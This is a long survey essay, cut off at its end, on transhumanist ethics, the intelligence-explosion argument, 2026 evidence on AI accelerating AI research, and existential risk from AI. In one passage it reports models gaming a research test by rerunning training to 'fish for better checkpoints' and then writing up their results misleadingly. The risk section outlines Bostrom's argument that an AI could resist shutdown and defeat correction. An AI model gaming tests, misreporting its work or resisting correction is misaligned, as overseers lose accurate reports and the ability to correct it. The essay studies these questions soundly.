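Allen Buchanan replied to Fukuyama that everyone who can reason about what people owe each other has the same moral status. If he is right, posthumans would be more powerful than us but would not have greater rights. Agar thinks they might have greater rights too. In Brennan's summary, Agar starts from three levels of moral status, in which rocks have none, sheep and toads have some, and persons have more. If there could also be a fourth level for "post-persons", it might be as acceptable to experiment on us for their benefit as we now think it is to experiment on mice for ours. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, agrees that Buchanan's reply fails but thinks a different one can succeed.

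Three levels of moral status are weak evidence for a fourth, but Agar's argument doesn't require certainty that a fourth exists. If we never create post-persons, no one's needs will outrank ours, and no post-person will exist to be deprived. This is persuasive on a person-affecting view, but on an impersonal view the absence of so many excellent lives could be a great loss.

Equal status protects unenhanced people only if posthumans respect it. The philosopher John Danaher explains in *Citizen Cyborg: Agar on Democratic Transhumanism* (2011) why Agar doubts that even conscientious posthumans would. Some philosophers base morality on rules that people would accept for their mutual advantage. Such rules treat everyone fairly because ordinary people are strong enough to obstruct each other. Posthumans might instead cooperate with us the way we cooperate with guide dogs, which get food and affection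 in return but no vote.

Other philosophers think we should do whatever has the best results overall. Danaher notes that even Peter Singer, who is known for his work on animal rights, accepts some experiments on animals. Posthumans with centuries ahead of them would lose more by dying than we would, so the same reasoning could justify their testing medicines on us.

We could at least argue with enhanced people, which a dog cannot do with us. Agar replies that advocates of radical enhancement have to show that such outcomes are very unlikely. Few inventions would have passed that test, and farming would have failed it because it made large-scale slavery possible. The test makes more sense for irreversible changes, and the arrival of a far more powerful group might be one.

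### Hughes's democratic answer

James Hughes set out the main alternative to a ban in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). He would base rights on being a person rather than being human, so that great apes, posthumans and perhaps some machines could have them. Posthumans would then have to respect ordinary people's autonomy, much as we now have to respect that of people with disabilities. In his 2007 letter he adds that governments should regulate unsafe enhancements and help everyone get the safe ones, as they did with literacy. The New Atlantis quotes his hope that enhancement will help average citizens know and pursue their own interests, and so strengthen democracy.

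Danaher objects that changing a moral ideal does not quickly change how people behave. Slavery, for example, lasted long after thinkers had rejected it. Annas and colleagues dismissed equal access to genetic improvement as "pie in the sky" when more than forty million Americans had no health insurance.

Hughes's proposal to share enhancements seems more useful than his proposal to redefine rights. If the danger comes from a gap in power, a cheap enhancement that most people take will do much more to reduce it than a new legal category will. But governments would have to start subsidising an enhancement before its first users had gained enough influence to block the subsidy. Rich people have a selfish reason to pay for poor people's vaccines, because infections spread, but they have less reason to share an advantage in getting into a good university.

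Hughes also raised a problem that sharing would not solve. In 2007 he asked whether we should let some posthumans remove all fellow-feeling for ordinary humans from their own minds. He thought society should make sure its descendants keep the capacity for solidarity, which means taking an interest in people's motives as well as their abilities.

### Making people more moral

Persson and Savulescu want to improve those motives directly, starting with ordinary people. They defend this view at length in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, give a shorter version, which runs as follows:

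1. It is easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Technology is giving more and more people the means to do enormous harm.
3. Our moral feelings evolved in small groups with simple tools, so we care too little about strangers and the distant future.
4. Education alone has improved those feelings too slowly.

Persson and Savulescu conclude that scientists should look urgently for drugs or genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. Harris, who thinks we have a duty to enhance people in most other ways, rejects this. He calls their first premise "manifestly absurd" and mentions a man who stopped a terrorist attack. But the man could do this only because an attack was under way. Persson and Savulescu point out that almost any driver could kill several people today by driving into a crowd, while few drivers will ever have the chance to save as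 many.

Harris's more important objection is that a treatment could take away our freedom by making it impossible to do wrong. He describes the space between knowing the good and doing it as "a region entirely inhabited by freedom". Persson and Savulescu answer that such a treatment would leave us as free as before, whether or not earlier causes fully determine our choices. If they do, the treatment only causes us to choose well more often. If they do not, the treatment cannot fully determine our choices either. In both cases, treated people would act for the same reasons kind people do now, and we do not think of kind people as unfree.

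This argument is convincing for a man who takes a pill to control his own temper, but much less so if the government makes him take it. Preventing the danger that Persson and Savulescu describe seems to require such compulsion. If one person in a million would use a weapon that could kill everyone, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people. A treatment that cured 99 percent of them would leave 80, and the people most likely to use such a weapon would be the last to volunteer. Whoever ran a compulsory programme would also need to be benevolent already, as Russell argued about physiologists with syringes. A modest rise in average altruism would help more with problems that depend on how most people behave, such as climate change.

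Harris continued the argument in *Moral Blindness* (2016), which distinguishes making people more motivated to be moral from making them behave better. The difference matters because a fanatic who is mistaken about what is right does more damage if he tries harder. Persson and Savulescu want education to continue alongside any treatment, but they think it is not enough because hatred of outsiders can return when resources run short, citing Rwanda and Yugoslavia in the 1990s. These examples also support a rival view. According to *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people extend their moral concern to outsiders when social conditions and institutions are suitable. If so, preventing shortages and building better institutions may do more good than changing brains.

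Experiments with drugs have been disappointing. Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, raised the most hope. In 2005 a team that included the economist Ernst Fehr gave it to men as a nasal spray before a game in which one player entrusts money to a stranger. Of the men given oxytocin, 45 percent handed over the maximum, compared with 21 percent of those given a placebo. But each group had only 29 men. In 2020 another team that included Fehr tried again with 677 participants and found no overall effect on trust.

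Even if oxytocin affects people, it may not do so in the way Persson and Savulescu want. In 2011 the psychologist Carsten De Dreu and his colleagues reported that it made Dutch men favour their own group over Germans and Arabs. Those experiments were also small, so their results need the same caution.

The antidepressant citalopram had a clearer effect in a 2015 study by the psychologist Molly Crockett and her colleagues. Volunteers on a placebo gave up about 44 pence for each electric shock they spared a stranger, while those on citalopram gave up 73 pence. But the drug also raised the amount people gave up to spare themselves, from 35 pence to 60, so it may have made them dislike shocks in general instead of making them kinder. Persson and Savulescu admit that moral enhancement is not imminent and may well take too long to arrive.

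### From posthumans to machine minds

Agar chose Hughes as one of his four main opponents in *Humanity's End* (2010). Hughes's *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026) argues that Agar's case holds against machine minds but not against enhanced humans.

Hughes imagines a woman who gets a brain implant for dementia and then a gene therapy that slows her ageing. She is still someone's daughter, and she still votes, pays taxes and grieves. He expects enhanced people like her to arrive one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate. He argues that superintelligent machines are instead arriving all at once, from companies that want profit and do not understand what they have made. He thinks even a benevolent machine would rule us if it were powerful enough and we could not understand it. He therefore wants "a conservative immigration policy for machines", in which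 states give them legal rights only as they earn our trust.

Part of Agar's case does not apply to machines. Species-relativism was mainly about whether we have reason to become something else, and nobody becomes a different being because a company builds an AI, so the example of the woman who loses interest in her old life does not apply. The fear of domination applies much better, as does the claim that we have no duty to create beings who would rule us. Agar had already made part of this connection. Bronstein's 2010 review mentions his warning that even an AI programmed to be friendly might see good reasons to eliminate humanity.

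Hughes's contrast between gradual enhancement and sudden machines is weaker. AI companies also improve their products step by step, so if small steps were enough to make enhancement safe, they would make AI safe too. Speed distinguishes the two better. Brennan's steps are a generation apart, which leaves time to see how people turn out, while AI companies release new models every few months.

Hughes also trusts enhanced people because they would keep human needs and loyalties. But in the same essay he calls billionaires today's hostile posthumans and says they already see their interests as separate from ours. If wealth can weaken the loyalty of unenhanced people, an enhancement that only billionaires could afford is unlikely to strengthen it. So Agar's warning about domination still applies to enhanced humans unless most people can get the enhancement, which Hughes called for in 2004.

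Hughes's new test for joining the moral community would also exclude great apes, which *Citizen Cyborg* was meant to include. He takes from Agar the idea that newcomers must live with us in rough equality and under moral codes that both sides can understand, and he says that only humans are known to qualify. He could avoid the problem by separating protection from citizenship, giving apes a right not to be harmed but no vote. A machine that could suffer might then deserve the same protection long before anyone trusted it with power.

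Immigration is also a misleading comparison in one respect. A country that turns away an immigrant keeps that person outside its borders, but a machine without legal rights can still run a power grid or break into a bank. Refusing it citizenship would not make it weaker. Hughes comes closer to answering Agar's fear when he writes that the democratic state must decide whether self-willed AI emerges. It would have to decide before such a machine existed, because afterwards the state might no longer be the stronger party.

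## The intelligence explosion: the argument, the forecasts and the record

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by AI systems designing better AI systems. If one happened, governments might have very little time to decide whether self-willed machines should exist. Some transhumanists look forward to an explosion anyway, because a superintelligence could develop other technologies they want, such as a cure for ageing, much sooner than human scientists could.

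### Good and Vinge

The argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and people would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

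The first step is sound. If people can build a machine that is a better designer than they are, it can presumably improve on their work. But it doesn't follow that its successor can make an equally large improvement, or that the series goes on for long, because a machine twice as good at design may face a problem four times as hard.

In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave a talk at a NASA symposium that made "the singularity" a common name for this event. In *The coming technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described four routes to superhuman intelligence. A computer might become intelligent by itself, or a large network might. People might become so closely linked to their computers that we could call them superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

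The last two routes are forms of human enhancement, so Vinge thought transhumanists could start the explosion by making themselves more intelligent. That would probably be slow. A child whose parents selected her as an embryo needs more than twenty years to become a scientist who can improve the method, while a company can train a new AI system in months. Most later writers have therefore concentrated on machines.

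### Chalmers's premises

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers, who is best known for his work on consciousness, turned Good's few sentences into an argument that critics could examine step by step. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wrote AI+ for a system more intelligent than any human and AI++ for a superintelligence, a shorthand that Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), a philosophy blog, also adopts. His premises are roughly these:

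1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise of Chalmers's argument is qualified by "absent defeaters", meaning unless something prevents it, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. The treaty that Yudkowsky wants would be a defeater, so he can accept the whole argument and still hope to stop the result. Chalmers also allows centuries for the first step and decades for the next, so someone could agree with him and expect nothing unusual this century.

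Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a kind of machine and that evolution produced it without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should eventually manage something equivalent. This is good evidence that human-level AI is possible, but weaker evidence about when it will come, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years.

Chalmers's second premise depends on how people produce human-level intelligence. Parents do it by having children, but having more children does not teach them how to produce more intelligent ones. The argument therefore requires a method that people can extend, so that more effort or better equipment gives a better result. Large language models seem to meet this condition, because companies have improved them for years by adding computing power and data.

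The third premise repeats the second many times. It relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If we can build something 10 percent better than ourselves, it can build something 10 percent better than itself, and so on. Chalmers thought denying the thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument. When he answered 26 commentaries on the paper, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis.

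### When the process runs away

A small example shows why the thesis matters so much. Suppose human ability to design AI is 1, and people build a system with an ability of 1.1, a gain of 10 percent. Each system then designs the next, and each gain is a fixed multiple of the one before.

| Each percentage gain, compared with the last | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
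| Half as large | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Equal | 1.61 | 2.59 | 6.73 |
| A fifth larger | 2.00 | 9.53 | about 86,000 |

In the top row, AI designs better AI, as Good said, but the improvement stops about 21 percent above human level. The proportionality thesis describes the middle row, where ability grows at a steady rate, like money at compound interest. In the bottom row, the growth rate itself keeps rising.

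Whether the middle row counts as an explosion depends on how long each round takes. If every round takes a year, a tenfold improvement takes 25 years. But a better designer might also work faster. If the first round takes a year and each system works faster in proportion to its ability, the second round takes about eleven months and the third about ten. Even infinitely many rounds would then take only eleven years in total, though some physical limit would stop the process before that. In the top row, faster work only gets the designers to the same ceiling sooner.

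### Kurzweil's merger and Bostrom's takeoff

Ray Kurzweil bases his prediction of the singularity on the growth of computing power. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted the computing power a given sum of money could buy and found that it had grown exponentially for a century, through mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes, transistors and chips. He calls this the law of accelerating returns, under which each generation of technology helps people make the next. He expected human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. By then, he thought, tiny devices in the bloodstream would connect human brains to computers, making people part of the superintelligence.

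Exponential growth in computing does not have to mean exponential growth in intelligence, which is the obvious weakness in Kurzweil's argument. Particular technologies also stop improving eventually. Kurzweil answers that a new technology has always replaced the exhausted one, which is true of his century of data but gives little assurance that it will happen again. The merger of humans and machines needs a further argument, because a trend in the price of chips doesn't show whether brains can keep pace with machines that companies replace every few months.

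In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. He called this transition the takeoff and described three speeds: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes, hours or days). He proposed that a system's rate of improvement equals the amount of effort put into improving it, weighted by the quality of that effort, divided by how hard the system is to improve. Once an AI supplies most of the effort itself, each improvement increases the effort, so the takeoff accelerates unless the difficulty of further progress grows faster than the effort does.

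Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was the least likely kind. Governments could pass laws and correct mistakes during a slow takeoff, but the outcome of a fast one would depend almost entirely on what people had prepared beforehand. Kurzweil's dates leave sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity, so his optimism rests partly on a fairly gradual timetable, as well as on the merger of humans with AI.

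### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that there will be no intelligence explosion. He says the idea rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers and Bostrom fail to defend them. The claim he disputes is that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, which is stronger than Chalmers's conclusion.

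He points out that good ideas get harder to find. Keeping chips improving at the same pace took about eighteen times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, according to a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues. An AI that improves itself should likewise make the easy improvements first. Believers in an explosion can accept all this, because AI would also increase the number of researchers. A company with one good artificial researcher can run thousands of copies of it.

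An intelligence explosion depends on whether research effort grows faster than research difficulty. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Wu (2026) tests this by multiplying the elasticities around the loop in which better AI does more research and more research improves AI. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a one percent change in another. Suppose that AI 10 percent better does 20 percent more research, an elasticity of 2, and that 20 percent more research makes AI 8 percent better, an elasticity of 0.4. The product is 0.8, so each gain is smaller than the last and the process dies out. If the second elasticity were 0.6, the product would be 1.2 and each gain would be larger than the last. Wu roughly calculates from existing data that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves in 2026, which supports Thorstad for now, though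 the loops seemed to be getting stronger.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people still had to do the rest, progress could be at most ten times faster. AI might take over the last tenth too, but research also needs experiments, and a smarter researcher cannot make the same chips finish a training run much sooner. Data may be another bottleneck. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public methods and data from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. An AI that invented better model designs would have sped up the smaller source of these gains, unless it could also find or make better data.

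His point about physical limits is less troubling for believers. Transistors cannot shrink for ever and data centres need electricity, but a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows at least human-level thought on far less power than AI companies now use. Physical limits would eventually stop an intelligence explosion, but AI might far surpass human intelligence before reaching them.

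Finally, Thorstad observes that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear gains, for example in chess ratings. The chess example is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it looks. On the usual rating scale, a player with a 400-point lead can expect to score ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player with an 800-point lead can expect to score a hundred. A linear gain in rating is therefore an exponential gain in those odds, and it was enough to take chess programs past every human.

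But this reply also creates a problem for Chalmers, whose argument needs "a proportionate increase in intelligence" to have a clear meaning. It has none if progress looks linear on one reasonable scale and exponential on another. It seems better to drop the general scale and measure whether AI speeds up AI research. Thorstad had to take most of his evidence from the history of human research, but since 2025 people have been able to study AI's effect on AI research directly.

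### What happened to the dated predictions

Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century. None did, and Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed forecasts, includes his. He also wrongly thought that designers would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and much of his paper is about how groups of neurons might store meaning. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of text, and their makers did not need such a theory.

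Vinge wrote in 1993 that we would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. By 2023 computers were superhuman at chess and protein folding, but not in general. He also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not ended.

In 1998 Bostrom predicted superhuman AI within the first third of this century. He estimated that it would need between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. He expected computers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. Supercomputers reached them in 2005 and 2018, so he was right about the timing of the hardware. But that much computing power did not produce human-level AI by itself. In a later postscript Bostrom put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%, and that date could still prove about right.

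Kurzweil has made enough predictions that we can count how many came true. He predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 2000, and one did in 1997. He also expected keyboards to be rare by 2019, but they were still common. Volunteers who checked his 1999 predictions for 2019 for the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged more than half of them plainly false. His date for human-level AI, 2029, has held up much better. Many researchers thought it absurdly early in 1999, and a number of them now think it is about right or even late.

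These writers mostly erred by expecting too much too soon, and they predicted hardware better than how people would use it. But a missed date does not refute the argument for an explosion, because that argument concerns what happens after human-level AI arrives. Sceptics have missed dates too. Many participants at the 2006 AI conference thought machines would never simulate human intelligence, and they now look overconfident.

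A newer forecast is specific enough to check more closely. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for this, although their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own forecast and found that AI had advanced in 2025 at about 65 percent of the pace in the scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75 percent.

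### Is AI at human level in AI research?

By late 2026 AI far outperformed nearly all humans at some tasks but did worse than an ordinary professional at others. OpenAI's models had produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, none met the standard it sets for employees. On a strict reading, then, the first of Chalmers's premises has not come true yet.

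However, an explosion may not require human-level ability at everything, as ability at AI research might be enough. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an October test of this ability at Epoch AI. The testers gave two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips, without internet access, to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

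GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous count, and 15 percent after the testers adjusted for how much its method slowed training. That gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both then wrote up their results misleadingly.

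The test is hard, because the testers chose a human idea that had already succeeded, and most human researchers would also fail to match a good published paper on demand. It also covers only one invention. But two newer models that apparently recalled the human method still could not fully match it, so carrying out an idea was a problem as well as coming up with one. The misleading write-ups also matter for Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks, because if a person has to check every result, that person's speed limits the whole process.

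### OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published figures that bear mainly on the second premise, which needs a method people can extend. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to score the model using the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to each correct token, averaged over a test set. A lower loss is better.

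Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in this kind of prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce the results in mathematics. These losses mean that the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 percent to 40 and then to 47. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

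In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), three researchers at the evaluation group METR, analysed the 13 models in OpenAI's data. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. The method evidently still produces improvements, which supports the second premise.

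This faster fall may not mean faster progress in what AI can do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the models became far more useful. Most of that improvement came from later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

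The reverse may now be happening, with a sharp break in the loss but no matching break in two capability indexes. To explain the gap, METR suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is only a hypothesis. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz cites, worries that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI tested the models on a fairly small set of its own code.

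The figures also don't show who or what caused the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation that fits the dates. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and a lot of unused computing power at once. If gw is right, OpenAI was catching up, and the acceleration is not evidence for the third premise.

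Pachocki also proposed that companies agree on limits, and cross each one only when they understand and can monitor their models well enough. Such an agreement would be a defeater in Chalmers's sense. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's equivalent curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. A company that had reached the limit could still improve its models through reinforcement learning, so the limit alone would not stop an intelligence explosion.

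### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The most direct evidence on the third premise comes from inside Anthropic, where a METR team spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the team's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credited AI with 80 percent of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

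The estimate is quite uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis and falling to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Readers also cannot check it properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that METR has close ties to the industry and that the report came out shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. A company about to sell shares benefits from a story about accelerating progress, though METR would have had to go along with it.

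*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, offers a rival explanation. The writer observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed that year, when it introduced models that reason step by step. Epoch AI had found an acceleration at about that time on three of its four measures. Nobody attributed that speedup to AI systems doing research, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

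METR partly agrees, since it thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The next year should help distinguish the two explanations. Anthropic's progress should continue at the new speed if the company made a single late jump, but keep getting faster if AI is doing more and more of the research.

Even if AI did cause the doubling, an intelligence explosion requires the resulting systems to bring about another acceleration, and then another. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. The crux for him is whether the loop gets faster with a fixed amount of computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation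 gives superintelligence within a year. The assumption that it compounds is the proportionality thesis, or something stronger.

### The forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts sharply five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The term means AI so good that a company would choose it alone over the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would be close to the machine Good described.

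As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had hardly moved their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. METR's report was the largest reason for the later change, so the new forecast is not independent evidence for any of the three premises, though it covers them all. If nostalgebraist's explanation is right, much of the reason for the change disappears.

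Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Even on the most aggressive settings, their earlier models had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4 percent. They mostly concluded that the models were wrong rather than the measurement, but could not say with confidence where the models had failed. METR's lower estimate for the whole acceleration is 1.4, and if AI accounts for the same share of it, the speed-up due to AI is only about 1.3.

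The group also used several simpler methods, which extended recent trends in different ways and gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Its main model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gave February 2027. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods start from figures about the same company, some of them reported by its own staff. Still, the forecast is specific and can be tested soon. If AI companies still prefer their best human researchers at the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed the companies down, Lifland and colleagues will have been wrong.

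## Existential risk: why some advocates of enhancement came to fear AI

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky probably did more than anyone else to spread the fear that AI could end humanity, and both had once wanted superintelligence to arrive early. Both still hoped for a posthuman future, and they expected so much from it that losing it seemed to them the worst thing that could happen. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres trace the academic study of existential risk to the same origin, finding that its first wave was based on an explicitly transhumanist worldview.

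### What counts as an existential catastrophe

In a transhumanist journal that he had co-founded, Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, however horrible, because the survivors could rebuild. He sorted the disasters that do qualify into four kinds:

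| Kind | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life on Earth dies out suddenly | A terrorist releases a doomsday virus |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never become posthuman | A world government stops technological progress for good |
| Shriek | Posthumans exist, but only in a narrow and undesirable form | One uploaded mind seizes power and suits itself |
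| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly loses what we value | Competition drives out everyone who spends time on play |

A crunch need not kill anybody. Bostrom would count it as a catastrophe if people lived in peace and comfort for a million years but had lost the chance to become posthuman. This makes sense if posthuman lives would be as good as he hopes. But Kass might call the same future a success, and a permanent worldwide ban on radical enhancement would be a catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) propose using "existential risk" to refer only to extinction, a concern that people who reject transhumanism can more easily share.

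Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25 percent. In one of his scenarios, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

He nevertheless wanted superintelligence early. He argued that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it could help them survive other inventions, such as microscopic robots that copy themselves and eat the biosphere. Inventing the robots first would do little to make superintelligence safer. This reasoning works only if superintelligence stays about equally dangerous however long people wait. If researchers need time to learn how to make it safe, building it early makes it more dangerous.

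### The arithmetic of *Astronomical Waste*

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how much humanity could lose. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10^13 stars. If each star supported ten billion people, 10^23 people could live there at once. Computers could run many more minds. He assumed that one star could power 10^42 operations per second and that a human brain performs about 10^17, so all the stars could support 10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 minds.

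If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means that 10^38 people never live. This is a weaker reason for haste than it seems, because galaxies last for billions of years and even a long delay uses up very little of that time. If people could use the stars for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose them 1 percent of the total. Raising the chance of getting there at all by one percentage point would gain them about as much. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, should accept a delay of more than ten million years in return for cutting existential risk by one percentage point.

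How much delay is justified to reduce extinction risk depends on how safe humanity would be afterwards. If people still faced a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction every century, they could expect to last about 100,000 years, and cutting the initial risk by one percentage point would justify about 1,000 years of delay. That is ten thousand times less than the earlier figure, but it still favours caution over haste.

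The more serious assumption is the impersonal view that preventing a happy life from beginning is as bad as losing one. On a person-affecting view, the 10^38 people who never come to exist lose nothing, while a delay of even eighty years would be terrible for people who might otherwise have lived to become posthuman. Bostrom returned to this comparison in 2026. But anyone who accepts the impersonal view has little reason to hurry superintelligence and a very strong reason to make it safe.

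### The argument for danger from AI

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the argument for danger from AI widely known. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. A mind can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal.
2. Most goals give an AI reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.
3. We do not know how to specify the right goals for a superintelligence, or how to make it adopt them.
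4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could defeat people's attempts to correct it.

Bostrom concludes that a superintelligence may well disempower or kill us, even if it doesn't hate anyone. An intelligence explosion would make this more likely by leaving less time to notice mistakes.

### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom argues that an agent's intelligence is independent of its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. A machine could be far better than humans at physics and strategy and still have no final goal except to make paperclips.

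In the 1990s, the young Eliezer Yudkowsky reasoned that if some things really are right, a superintelligence would find out what they are and do them, so people should build one as fast as possible. He co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build one. Within a few years he had decided that a machine could learn everything about right and wrong without being motivated to do what is right. His institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned to making AI safe, and later to campaigning against building superintelligence.

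Some scholars still hold a view like his old one. In a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said she did not believe a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values". Chalmers noted that if Kant was right to connect rationality with morality, a more rational machine might also be more moral.

In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that people who believe AI poses an existential risk use "intelligence" in two senses. In the first sense, a superintelligent machine surpasses humans at every kind of thinking, so it should also be able to think about whether its goals are worth having. In the second, intelligence is only the ability to find means to a fixed goal. A machine with only that ability cannot question its goal, so it is not superintelligent in the first sense.

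A machine could think about its goals and decide to keep them, as most parents would if they asked themselves whether they should love their children so much. A machine that was good only at finding ways to achieve its goals would also be dangerous if those ways included hacking and persuasion. Nor would understanding morality make a machine moral, just as a con artist can understand honesty without being honest. So it is hard to deny that a brilliant mind could have terrible goals. This does not show that an AI is likely to have them, since nobody will choose its goals at random. Companies train AI on human writing and reward it for being helpful, which might give it goals close enough to ours.

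### Resources and shutdown

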